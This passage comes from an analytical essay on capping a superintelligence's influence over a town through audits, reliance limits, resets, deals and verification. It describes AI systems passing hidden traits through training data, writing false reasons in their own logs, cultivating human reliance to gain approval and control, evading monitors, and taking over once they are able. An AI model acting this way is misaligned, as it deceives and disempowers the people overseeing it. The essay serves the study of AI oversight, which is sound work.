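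When asked for its favourite animal or tree, the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the data consisted of computer code. In another experiment, the student of a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the data. The transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues did not know how it worked, and cautioned that the traits they tested were simple.

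In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design on models that anyone can download and inspect. Their teacher continued lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything else, trained the student on 10,000 of the rest, and then asked it 50 questions 100 times each. In most of the experiments, they trained only a small add-on to the student, a common way to save money called LoRA. The effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole model instead. Llama 3.1 models did not show it at all.

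Transmission also depended on the instruction at the start of each conversation. One student model, trained under an instruction that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the test used the same instruction. When the instruction called it Qwen, the figure was 0.9%, below the baseline of 8.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that this way of transmitting behaviour is unstable. They could not examine the training of GPT-4.1 in the same way, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

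A sender could not rely on such a fragile effect, but an auditor could easily miss it. Someone who tested that student only under the name Qwen would have concluded that it had no interest in wolves. These experiments don't show that lists of numbers can influence people, who are not copies of the model that wrote the lists. The finding is more relevant to any AI that helps the town with the audit. If the town trained that AI on the superintelligence's output, and the two had a common origin, people could not rule out hidden influence by reading the training data.

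### What the town could audit instead

An auditor could examine the superintelligence's internal records, its conduct or its effects on people. Any auditor the parties appoint will be less capable than the superintelligence, and how much that matters depends on which of these they ask the auditor to examine.

#### Internal records

Internal records could show why the medicines were late, which neither the ledger nor the voters can. Cloud and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring a model's internal mechanisms because its output may look harmless. Nief and colleagues give an idea of the work involved. They switched their add-on off and on at individual words and traced most of the effect in some students to the word "Qwen" in the opening instruction. But they had complete control of a fairly small model, could rerun it as often as they liked, and already knew which animal they were looking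 for.

The auditor would also have to trust the records. The National Computer Security Center required the trusted computing base to protect the recording mechanism and the records from tampering. It suggested storing the records on a device that can add entries but not change old ones, where a long gap would be a warning sign, or sending them to a separate computer. It also wanted the auditor and the system's administrator to be different people. One option was to let one person switch the audit off and only another switch it back on, so that nobody alone could stop the recording, misuse the system and then restart it.

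A superintelligence that ran its own computers would also keep the records used to audit it. The town would therefore need recording equipment that its own engineers understood and that the superintelligence could not alter.

An auditor would have far too much to read. The Center described two ways to deal with this. Administrators can choose beforehand which events to record, though it is very hard to predict which ones will matter, or they can record everything and search it later, which may slow the system. The town should probably record everything, because its auditor may need years to learn what to look for. Even a complete and unaltered record might mislead, since the superintelligence could write down reasons that were not its real ones, and an auditor who can't follow the underlying computation couldn't check them.

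#### Conduct against a published rule

This audit requires the least from the auditor. If the superintelligence has published its prices and delivery dates, a clerk can compare them with the invoices and the ledger. The published rule defines innocent conduct, so the clerk doesn't have to estimate what is normal. False alarms are unlikely unless the rule is vague or allows excuses. If storms excuse a late delivery, for example, the town needs its own weather records to check the claim.

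The auditor also needs to see all of the superintelligence's acts together. In the earlier example of the two lotteries, a clerk who checked only deliveries and another who checked only invoices would both have reported no problems. Neither would see private conversations across the river.

A conduct audit cannot reveal how the superintelligence uses the choices the rule permits. If it may pick one of eight delivery days each month, any of those days complies with the rule, even if it chose the day to annoy voters. But those choices can carry at most 36 bits a year. By confirming that the superintelligence made no other choices, the auditor can enforce a cap on the total without detecting a signal. This avoids the main weakness of the old audits, which depended on recognising covert use when it occurred.

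#### Effects on people

Only an audit of effects could find influence that involves no act by the superintelligence, as when the council dropped a tax out of fear. It would also be the hardest audit to carry out, because the auditor would need to know what people would have done otherwise and have many similar cases to compare.

Suppose the compact lets the superintelligence get its way in 60% of evenly balanced votes, and it gets its way in 75%. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation and a 20% risk of missing the breach, the test needs about 60 votes, which would take 60 years at one such vote a year. The auditor could get results sooner by tracking many aspects of town life at once, but with 100 measures and the same 5% risk for each, about five would raise a false alarm every year even if the superintelligence did nothing.

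The auditor would have to combine many pieces of evidence, each too weak to be suspicious on its own. Ker describes the same problem for messages that a sender hides across many pictures. Neither side has a single best strategy, so a predictable auditor is at a disadvantage. In 2010, Ker still listed how to combine the evidence well as an open problem.

The auditor would also have to know which result the superintelligence wanted in each of the 60 votes. A superintelligence that expected this test could argue publicly for the losing side in votes it did not care about, and so appear to have less influence than it had.

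## Would the limit hold over a long relationship?

A limit that is low enough at the start might not stay low enough, because people may rely on a superintelligence more as they use it, and the same message then has a larger effect. Oberman studies this problem for an AI that can only give advice. He asks whether a safeguard set from outside still guarantees anything once the AI has had time to change how closely people follow its advice.

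### How advice builds reliance

One of Oberman's examples is a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later the driver follows it turn by turn and couldn't work out the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places, but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

The model represents this habit by $\varepsilon_t$, the share of the person's conduct that follows the advice in round $t$. Let $m_t$ be the adviser's message in that round. Let $p_0(y)$ be the chance that situation $y$ comes next if the person does what they would have done anyway, and $p_1(y)$ the chance if they do what the message tells them. The actual chance is a weighted average of the two:

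$$p(y) = (1-\varepsilon_t)\,p_0(y) + \varepsilon_t\,p_1(y).$$

The second equation describes how reliance changes:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Each round, a fraction $\delta$ of the existing reliance fades. The message then causes a fraction $\eta(m_t)$ of the conduct that did not yet follow the advice to follow it. Flattering or engaging messages have a high $\eta$, and a plain answer has an $\eta$ of zero. Without fading, a message with an $\eta$ of 1% raises reliance from 20% to 20.8%. An adviser that sends such a message every round pushes reliance towards $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$, which is 100% without fading and 50% if 1% fades each round.

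### When it pays to cultivate reliance

Suppose the person rates every message and the adviser tries to maximize approval. The adviser can send the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a "cultivating" message, which builds reliance but is slightly less helpful and so gets $c$ less approval. Oberman assumes that reliance also raises approval, by $\alpha\varepsilon$, because people who already defer to an adviser second-guess it less.

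Cultivation is then an investment, and whether it pays depends on the adviser's patience. Let approval in the next round be worth $\gamma$ times as much to the adviser as approval now. If reliance doesn't fade, a first cultivating message pays for itself when

$$\gamma > \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c}.$$

In Oberman's main example, $\alpha = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, so the threshold is $0.1/0.11$, or about 0.909. An adviser with $\gamma = 0.95$ is patient enough. Its first cultivating message costs 0.1 at once and adds 0.01 to its approval in every later round, which is worth

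$$0.01 \times (0.95 + 0.95^2 + \cdots) = 0.01 \times 19 = 0.19.$$

If something resets reliance to zero after a fixed number of rounds, the adviser has less time to make up the initial loss from cultivating it. In a 15-round session, the first message can raise approval in only 14 later rounds. That gain is worth 0.097, which is less than 0.1, so the adviser never cultivates reliance. In a 16-round session, the gain is 0.102, which is enough for the adviser to start cultivating it. The same formulas give the following figures for longer sessions.

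| Rounds before a reset | Cultivating messages | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 27 | 24% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No reset | 64 | 47% |

The adviser sends all its cultivating messages first, because reliance gained early benefits it for longer. Each message adds less reliance than the one before, until the gain no longer justifies sending another. From then on the adviser gives only the most helpful answers. Oberman compares this to a firm that sells cheaply to attract customers who will find it hard to leave, then raises its prices. A more patient adviser builds more reliance before it stops, reaching about 90% with $\gamma = 0.99$.

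This would make a trial period a poor test of a superintelligence. In a short trial, the adviser might give only helpful answers because cultivation would not be worthwhile. Once people had signed a long compact, it might start cultivating under the same rewards. An auditor who arrived after the 64th message would also see only helpful answers.

Even if a superintelligence doesn't care about approval, the argument holds as long as people's reliance on it would serve one of its aims. If it wanted to buy the town's water rights, for instance, it would have reason to put some effort into getting the council to usually take its advice. A party to a compact meant to last for generations is also likely to be patient.

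An adviser may give up less by cultivating than Oberman assumes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users rated conversations that could distort their beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over their personal decisions more favourably than the average conversation. If cultivating messages win approval immediately, even an impatient adviser has reason to send them, and short sessions offer no protection. The evidence is indirect, since the ratings covered whole conversations and came only from people who chose to give them. Users also gave much lower ratings when the conversation showed that they had acted on the advice against their own values, often with signs of regret.

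### A check at the start

The simplest safeguard is to test the adviser once, before anyone relies on it, but this can miss later growth in reliance. The testers might confirm that $\varepsilon$ is no more than 1% and that no message can shift the probabilities of what happens next by more than the current $\varepsilon$. No message can fail the second test, however large $\varepsilon$ grows, because people follow the advice only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. In the example without resets, reliance rises from zero to 47% while every message passes.

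Oberman proves that this check can't rule out an almost total loss of control. A patient enough adviser can push reliance arbitrarily close to 100%, however low it starts. A stricter test of each message wouldn't help, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was about to do. The superintelligence could agree with the town council for two years and cause no displacement, but the council might have stopped checking by the time the first self-serving recommendation arrived.

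### A cap that stays in force

A cap on $\varepsilon$ that applies in every round does give a guarantee. To state it, Oberman scores each round between 0 and 1 by how well things go for the person, and discounts later rounds by $\gamma$. The best possible total is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 when $\gamma = 0.95$. He then compares what the person could achieve without the adviser with what they can still secure whatever the adviser says. If reliance never exceeds $\bar\varepsilon$, the difference is at most

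$$\frac{\bar\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For a cap of 1%, the formula allows a loss of $0.01 \times 400 = 4$ out of a possible 20. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice because the adviser can interfere in every round, and a single bad step can spoil all the rounds after it. The formula soon becomes useless as the cap rises, since at 5% it allows a loss of all 20.

The loss is much smaller when one round has no effect on the next. If the person makes the same choice again each day, a cap of 1% limits the loss to 0.2 out of 20. The cap therefore protects people much better against mistakes they can correct than against permanent ones.

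Oberman shows this with a world that has one good state and one bad state, where nobody can leave the bad one. Permanently selling the town's water rights would be an example. Suppose the superintelligence recommends the sale in every round and the council agrees 1% of the time. The expected loss, discounted to the start, is 3.2 out of 20, which is within the limit of 4. Yet the chance that the town has sold its water rights is 63% after 100 rounds and 95% after 300. The discounted loss stays low because, with $\gamma = 0.95$, a loss in round 100 counts for less than a hundredth of the same loss today. People drafting a compact for their grandchildren would have good reason to reject that discount.

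Lowering the cap after the sale would not bring the water back. The adviser also still has a motive to cultivate reliance under a cap, because the adviser gains by raising it as far as the cap allows.

The cap also restricts an adviser that does no harm, and limits how much good it can do. If an adviser always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway, the person loses nothing in practice. But they can secure less than before, because they could not resist if the adviser changed its behaviour.

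### Resets

A reset returns reliance to a low level at fixed intervals. In the example, a reset every 15 rounds removes the adviser's motive to cultivate reliance. A reset every 11 rounds would remove it even for an extremely patient adviser, because an adviser who loses 0.1 by sending a message and gains 0.01 in each later round needs ten later rounds to recover the loss.

To choose the interval, the parties would have to know how good the adviser is at building reliance. If each message captured 5% of the remaining conduct instead of 1%, the longest safe session at $\gamma = 0.95$ would be three rounds. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at this, and the town would have trouble finding out how good.

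Resets also work only by reducing the adviser's motive to cultivate reliance. An adviser that did so for some reason other than approval could still raise reliance from zero to 13% within 15 rounds, or to 77% if each message won over 10%. If it used that influence to push the town into an irreversible decision, the next reset would not undo it. The parties might therefore want both a cap, to limit the influence at any one time, and resets, to make building it less worthwhile.

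It is also unclear what would reset a person. Oberman describes a reset as a memory wipe, but wiping the adviser's memory does not remove the user's habits. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Even when the chatbot kept no information from one day to the next, people became more willing to follow its advice, by about 0.08 standard deviations per session. Their willingness did not rise significantly faster with a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. After five days, users of either version also felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice.

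These effects are small, and the study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would accept impossible suggestions, and found that they accepted them no more often from personalised chatbots than from the plain one. But the steady rise suggests that the town would have to undo the effect on its people as well as reset its adviser. It could go without advice for several months, or elect councillors who had never worked with the superintelligence. Those councillors would already have been influenced, though, if they had grown up in a town where everyone took its advice.

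### What the model leaves out

The model represents one person's reliance on one adviser as a single number. A real person might trust the superintelligence completely about medicines but not at all about taxes. This simplification is fairly harmless, and matters less than the model's other omissions, because the parties could set a separate cap for each subject.

Over a long relationship, the adviser may change what people want. If the superintelligence persuaded the council that a town does not need to own its water, the councillors would sell the rights of their own accord. They would not be deferring to anyone, so $\varepsilon$ could be zero. Oberman leaves this problem for future work.

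People may also lose skills. If the town's engineers stop designing waterworks, they will be worse at it when they next have to work alone, and neither a cap nor a reset prevents that. The loss also distorts the baseline. If the parties measure influence against what the council can do today without help, they will never count the decline in its abilities as influence, even if the superintelligence caused it.

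The model also leaves out people who reason from what they hear. They can still be influenced, like the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. Oberman points out that someone who makes the best use of the messages can do at least as well as someone who ignores them, so his limit on the loss holds for that person too. The limit may not hold for people who reason badly, or who reason well from facts that the superintelligence has selected.

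The model's most important omission may be the reliance that good advice builds. The driver in Oberman's own example stopped checking the directions because they were usually right, without any flattery. A superintelligence that gave the council honest and excellent advice would probably gain its trust in the same way, so removing the motive to cultivate reliance would achieve little. A cap could still limit reliance, but the council would sometimes have to reject advice it had every reason to think was right.

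### Who would enforce the cap?

Oberman's guarantee holds only if the adviser cannot influence the cap. He acknowledges that institutions are made up of people who use the adviser themselves, and that his result covers a single relationship, not a whole society.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers the larger case and argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Governments that live on oil revenue have less need to listen to their citizens, and the same could happen if AI did most of the work. This could happen without anyone planning it, because firms and states that hand decisions to AI may outperform the ones that don't. Elections would continue, but politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. Oversight boards could also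 remain in place without real control.

People also can't rely on one institution to protect them from the failure of another. If AI took most jobs and the state supported everyone from taxes on AI, people would depend on a state that no longer relied on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the limits give up real benefits, and the temptation to get around the limits grows with those benefits.

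The town's cap would come under the same pressure. The clerks who enforced it would take the same medicines and consult the same superintelligence as everyone else. In an epidemic they would have good reason to relax the cap, and they might well ask the superintelligence how far to go.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection has less force here, because most of that progress must already have happened before anyone could make a compact with a superintelligence. It is still unclear whether people would let their influence decline without reacting.

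Human review of programming agents is an early example of a check that weakened with use. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, can ask for permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests, and reviewing them can become a habit. The company has made automatic approval the default on most plans. It reports that this did at least as well as human review on every measure it tested, so the change may have been sensible. But it also shows how people can lose a check without anyone attacking it, because once the check becomes a formality, there is a good argument for dropping it.

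People also seem to give AI more control as they gain experience with it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying some attention. In a survey of 448 developers, *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) found that developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy from it, while years of experience in software made no clear difference. Neither finding proves that use causes reliance, because the tools improved over time and people who trust AI may use it more.

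Evidence from outside programming is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in Claude's user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though they stayed below 10% and the researchers could not identify why. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, each severe form occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked to a flattering AI came to prefer friends and family over AI as advisers by a margin 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to a neutral one. This difference appeared early and persisted, whereas in Oberman's example reliance builds up over dozens of rounds.

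### Caps per second and per message

A limit on how much the superintelligence sends would not reveal growing reliance on it. Suppose the compact allows it one yes/no recommendation before each council decision. It then sends at most one bit per decision, however much the council trusts it. If a decision is otherwise evenly balanced and the council follows the recommendation with probability $\varepsilon$, the superintelligence gets the result it wants with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$.

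| Reliance | Bits sent | Chance of the result it wants | Capacity over the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 50.5% | 0.00007 bits |
| 20% | 1 | 60% | 0.029 bits |
| 47% | 1 | 74% | 0.17 bits |

The capacity over the result grows more than 2,000 times between the first row and the last, although the messages are no longer or more frequent. When a computer's covert channel speeds up, it is usually because somebody has installed faster hardware, but here using the channel is enough to increase its capacity. In Oberman's example, the council would pass 2% reliance after three cultivating messages and 20% after 23. Those levels correspond to the limits suggested earlier, 51% for the sale of the water rights and 60% for the water tariff.

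The parties would therefore have to limit the effect on decisions, keep measuring it, and also set a limit for the whole relationship. If the town faces one irreversible decision a year, a steady 1% reliance gives the superintelligence a 63% chance of settling at least one within a century. To keep that chance below 5%, average reliance in those decisions would have to be about 0.05%. Taking no advice on irreversible decisions would be simpler, but the council might then make worse ones.

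*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a way to measure whether people still check what they approve. Testers mix materially incorrect proposals with real ones, see whether reviewers notice, and block the incorrect ones before they take effect. The town could plant bad recommendations among those sent to the council and record how many it accepts. This could show whether the council was becoming careless, but it would not reveal influence through advice that looks sound and mainly serves the superintelligence.

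Loose limits would be fairly easy to check this way. If the council rejected 14 planted recommendations in a row, the town could be 95% confident that it accepted fewer than 20% of them. To show that it accepted fewer than 1%, the council would have to reject about 300 in a row. At one a week, that would take almost six years, during which the council's reliance could change a lot.

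## Could a compact make the limit binding?

A compact could bind a superintelligence only as long as people could ensure that a breach would leave it worse off. The Department of Defense did not face this problem when it wrote the Orange Book, because it was judging a product it could refuse to buy. The product's trusted computing base also controlled when each program ran and what it could read, and a leaking program could not change either.

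In the town, the limit applies to the stronger party, which may also own much of the medium that carries its influence, such as the works, the delivery lorries and perhaps the telephone lines. Lampson's customer would face a similar problem if she had to run the service on its owner's computer.

### What could replace the trusted computing base?

The town could rely on physical barriers, such as the river and the medicine warehouse. Ordinary engineers can understand a locked storeroom, and it works whether or not the superintelligence means well. But a barrier stops only a party that can't get past it or persuade somebody to open it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that even an AI sealed inside an isolated computer can act on the world through its human operators. Barriers are also easiest to build before the superintelligence arrives, because afterwards the town might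 have to buy the locks from it.

A verified design would be more convenient, because people would hardly need to watch a superintelligence if they could prove it was incapable of exceeding the cap. The town's engineers wouldn't have to find the proof themselves, since a small program can check a proof written by a far more capable system. But they would have to state what the proof should show, and for a 60% limit on the tariff's chance of passing, that statement would have to cover the behavior of voters as well as the machine.

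Schroeder de Witt adds that agents that learn from experience generally have no complete specification to check them against. Such an agent may write programs that people can certify, but certifying those programs covers only part of the agent. The town could still use proofs for narrow jobs, such as confirming that the program at the order desk follows the published price list. It would then need to make sure that the certified program was the one running.

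Another AI could do the checking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI", which would have no goals and would only explain events and estimate probabilities. It could assess each act another AI proposed and block any that was too likely to cause harm. In the town, it might estimate how a delivery schedule would affect the tariff vote before the lorries left. This would be the most direct way to apply the cap, because the cap itself limits probabilities.

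Schroeder de Witt doubts that a more capable monitor would solve the problem, because it would mainly get better at reading messages and reducing capacity, while more capable senders would get better at choosing the bit that does the most damage. His objection is weaker against a monitor that estimates effects. But that monitor would have to foresee whatever the superintelligence could foresee, and the townspeople would have to give it almost as much trust as they had hoped to avoid giving the superintelligence. A rival superintelligence might have both the ability and a motive to expose breaches, especially if it wanted the town's trade for itself. But it might also make a deal with the first one at the town's expense.

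The remaining thing that could make the limit binding is the superintelligence's own interest in keeping the agreement. Nobody has to build that interest or outwit anyone to maintain it. However, it is reliable only while the superintelligence has something to lose, and much of the literature on agreements with advanced AI is about how to give it something to lose.

### Why would a superintelligence keep an agreement?

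Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat people and AIs with different goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because if an AI broke it and won, no working court would be left to hear the case. They propose giving AIs the legal right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue. A court can enforce an ordinary contract, such as one for the sale of a vaccine, and many such contracts could eventually be worth more to each side than victory.

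In their illustrative figures, a successful surprise attack is worth 10, once, and a round of honest trade is worth 4 to each side. Three rounds are worth 12, so a side that expects at least three more rounds should keep trading. The result depends on how much the superintelligence gains from trade. If it values each round at 95% of the one before, endless trade worth $r$ a round is worth

$$r(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \cdots) = 20r.$$

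Trade then beats an attack only if $r$ is more than 0.5. If a superintelligence needed less and less from people, $r$ could fall below that level.

Salib and Goldstein think that the incentive to trade would remain even after a great deal of progress in AI. An AI could ignore the damage from conflict only if it could win with few losses, before people could destroy the resources it wanted. It could also gain by hiring people even if it did every job better than they did. For example, it might pay them to maintain its servers so that it could use scarce computing time for something more valuable. If electricity were scarce instead, people would be competing with the AI for something they need to survive. The town sells electricity to the superintelligence, so the town would want to know whether the superintelligence was short of computing time or electricity.

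A stable peace can also be a bad bargain for the weaker side. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40% of the total to each side, so each prefers any settlement that gives it more than 40%. By the same arithmetic, if the superintelligence had a 95% chance of winning, war would be worth 76% to it and 4% to people. The two sides could still settle, but people could not count on getting more than 4%. Similarly, the town might get a compact but have little say over how tight the cap was.

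Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights they propose. The law might forbid AIs from investing in political influence or weapons, and require them to log what they use their computing power for. A breach might cause no immediate damage, so Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much it helped the AI escape human control. Their point about courts also applies to influence, though the effect would be slower, because a superintelligence with enough influence over the town's judges would never lose a case.

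The size of the penalty also depends on the chance of detection. If a breach is worth $g$ to the superintelligence, and the town catches it with probability $p$ and then imposes a loss of $F$, the breach doesn't pay when

$$pF > g.$$

If the town catches one breach in five, it needs a penalty of more than 500 to deter a breach worth 100 to the superintelligence. But the town can't take away more than the superintelligence has to lose. If all the superintelligence's trade with the town is worth 200 to it, even a threat to end that trade deters only breaches worth less than 40. The threat might be enough to protect low-stakes decisions, such as the library's opening hours, but not high-stakes ones, such as water rights.

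Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concerns deals with weaker AIs that secretly work against their developers but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Developers would offer to pay such an AI to reveal its aims and stop its sabotage. A foundation would hold most of the money until investigators with better tools could examine the stored records and judge whether the AI had kept its word. The AI would have a reason to comply because its alternatives are poor and it gets paid only if people remain in charge.

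Redwood Research expects a powerful AI with an unlimited appetite for resources to ignore such an offer and try to take over. *Dealmaking (AI)*, a summary of this research, lists the usual assumptions, including that the AI has no decisive advantage and that it thinks people could detect non-compliance. Both assumptions might fail for a superintelligence. Judging it later would also require investigators more capable than it is. The town might never have such investigators, but it should store the records in case a trustworthy AI could one day read them.

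The researcher Alexa Pan says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that the AI only has to act as if it could make deals. It must believe the offer, though it need not be conscious, and developers can plant false beliefs in their AIs. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* tries to let AIs trust a company's honest offers. The town would need similar credibility. If the council could tighten the cap whenever it liked, the superintelligence would gain less by respecting the cap.

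*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats a promise not to take over as much harder to verify than a confession, since an AI could give up one hidden route to power and keep another. It also warns that an AI's values may change after it agrees to a deal, and suggests shorter, renewable deals. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes fixed terms, such as 2026 to 2028, with payment afterwards if people can verify that the AI complied. Renewal would suit a cap on influence, because people's reliance on the superintelligence also changes. But each renewal would give the stronger party another chance to ask for looser terms.

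*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is more pessimistic, predicting that a deal with an AI bent on preserving itself would probably last only until the AI could take over. People keep agreements when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and that balance might not exist with a superintelligence.

None of these works proposes a cap on influence in measured units, and nobody seems to have published one for a superintelligence. Oberman's ceiling on reliance comes closest, since it is a number, but it covers only one person and one adviser. Armstrong and O'Rorke's limit on an oracle's messages is in bits, but it is meant to prevent escape. Salib and Goldstein suggest banning the purchase of political influence outright.

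### How arms control dealt with imperfect checking

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for treaties between parties that distrust each other and can't check everything. The foreword to Krass's 1985 book on verification, written at the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, states that total certainty is unobtainable and raises the question of what scale of evasion would matter militarily. Under the US standard described in the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a treaty was effectively verifiable if the United States was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat.

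Under this standard, a few hidden missiles might go unnoticed, as long as the other side would find out before there were enough to matter. Like a bandwidth cap, the standard allows a small amount of what it forbids. But it sets that amount by what the injured side could still do in response, whereas the Orange Book based its highest limit on the speed of a terminal.

The two sides relied mostly on their own means of observation, such as satellites. From the 1980s their treaties also required them to exchange data, notify each other of certain events and admit inspectors. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2019) explains that these treaties set up no independent body to judge disputes or enforce compliance. Each government judged whether the other was complying and raised any doubts in a joint commission. UNIDIR considers this approach effective.

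Each government could also answer a violation by building more weapons of its own, which helped. The town has no equivalent, because it can't offset the superintelligence's influence by gaining influence over the superintelligence. It could hold a vote again, refuse advice for a year or buy from somebody else. Ifft writes in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* that even between nuclear powers, the response to violations has probably been the weakest part of the system.

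Influence is also harder to find than missiles, because satellites can't photograph it. In a 2021 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a former Senate intelligence staff member argues that a treaty covering smaller, more mobile and more easily hidden weapons would need stricter verification than New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty. By that reasoning, a compact on influence would need even stricter verification.

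### What would "in time" mean?

A response is in time if the town can detect the breach, decide what to do and do it before the harm becomes irreversible:

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{harm}}.$$

A country needs years to build a significant number of missiles, which gives its opponent some time to respond, but a superintelligence might need only days to tip a decision. The statistical test described earlier would take about 60 years to show that the superintelligence was winning 75% of close votes instead of the permitted 60%, and by then the town could have been without its water rights for half a century.

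Fast detection may not be enough either. Suppose the superintelligence stops delivering medicines to put pressure on the council. The clerk notices the same day, but the council takes two weeks to meet and vote, and another supplier then needs six months to start deliveries. The council could refuse to give in if the warehouse held seven months' supply, enough to cover the six and a half months' delay. It holds only three months' supply, so the council must give in or let patients go without.

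The town could also give itself more time by requiring two votes, a year apart with an audit between them, before any sale of water rights took effect. Such a delay would be harmless for most irreversible decisions, which are seldom urgent, but not for an evacuation.

The superintelligence could also increase the left side of the inequality. If it persuaded the council to close the warehouse as a waste of money, no tariff vote would change, but the town would lose months in which to respond. Any influence that weakens the town's ability to respond, however small its other effects, is therefore a compact's equivalent of a militarily significant violation. The parties should put decisions that affect this ability in the strictest grade.

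Salib and Goldstein suggest that people also keep some means of inflicting losses in a conflict, such as an off switch that works only some of the time or an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips. These might discourage an attack, but a threat to cripple chip production over a late delivery would not be credible, so the town would need smaller penalties for smaller breaches.

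### A specimen clause

A clause for the town might read as follows. The last column picks out the words most likely to cause it to fail.

| Part | Text | Weakest term |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The superintelligence shall leave to the town its elections, laws, budget and courts, and any decision likely to affect them. | "likely to affect" |
| Authorised influence | It may trade on its published terms, send warnings to the flood office, and answer written questions from a majority of the council. | "answer" |
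| Baseline | The parties shall measure influence against what would happen if it kept to the published terms, which the town shall help to draft. | "help to draft" |
| Measure | Its influence on a decision is the highest chance of any chosen result that it could bring about through all its acts together. | "could bring about" |
| Limit | Where a decision would otherwise be even, that chance shall not exceed 60%, or 51% if the decision is irreversible. No serious harm shall become more than twice as likely. | "otherwise be even" |
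| Records | The town shall record every act that reaches it, on equipment that it owns. The superintelligence shall log its use of computing power. | "every act" |
| Response to a breach | The town may hold the vote again, suspend advice for a year and reduce its purchases. Deliveries of medicine shall continue. | "hold the vote again" |
| Review | Every five years, after six months without advice, the townspeople shall vote to renew, change or end the compact. | "end" |

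Almost anything the superintelligence does is "likely to affect" the budget, so a broad reading of the domain would forbid trade. A narrow reading might leave out the appointment of the clerk who counts the votes. The parties would need many definitions. According to Ifft, the START I treaty on nuclear weapons had 124, even though it mostly covered objects that inspectors could count.

The authority to "answer" a question includes choosing which true facts to mention. The town could demand every relevant fact, but the council might then get 10,000 pages and ask for a summary. "Help to draft" is weak because the town needs the medicines more than the superintelligence needs the town. If the superintelligence insists on terms that favour it, the influence of those terms falls outside the cap.

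Establishing what the superintelligence "could bring about" requires knowing how people would respond to acts it has never tried. The compact could put the burden of proof on the superintelligence, which knows the most about this, but it would then be supplying the evidence on its own compliance. A safer rule is to limit the superintelligence to a list of choices that the town can count, and to presume a breach whenever it acts outside that list.

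The superintelligence could dispute the limit by claiming that a vote was never going to be "even". The town could take a secret poll before each important vote, but the superintelligence might already have influenced the answers. The words "every act" also leave out influence that reaches the town through travellers, newspapers and other towns. A log of how the superintelligence used its computing power would help here. If the log showed that it had spent a week simulating the tariff vote, the auditor would have grounds for an inquiry without having intercepted any message.

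If the superintelligence expected to lose a vote, it could exploit the right to "hold the vote again" by committing an obvious breach in favour of the side it opposed. The council should therefore be free to let a result stand, and the main penalty should fall on the superintelligence's trade. A vote to "end" the compact also means little if the town can't manage alone. The six months without advice would give people some idea of whether they could, though the medicines would still be arriving.

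### Simpler standards

The parties might prefer a simpler rule that bans particular acts outright. A superintelligence that trades with the town can't meet a general standard of zero influence, but the compact could forbid it, for instance, to communicate with anyone about the water rights. A single letter about them would then prove a breach.

A ban on only intended steering would be closer to ordinary ideas of wrongdoing. The superintelligence could still raise wages by hiring electricians, and the parties would not need a baseline or a measure. However, the town would need evidence of motive, and a superintelligence could usually find an innocent reason for the schedule it preferred. It is also harder to distinguish intending an effect from merely foreseeing it when one party foresees nearly everything. The ban would still be worth having for cases where internal records revealed a plan.

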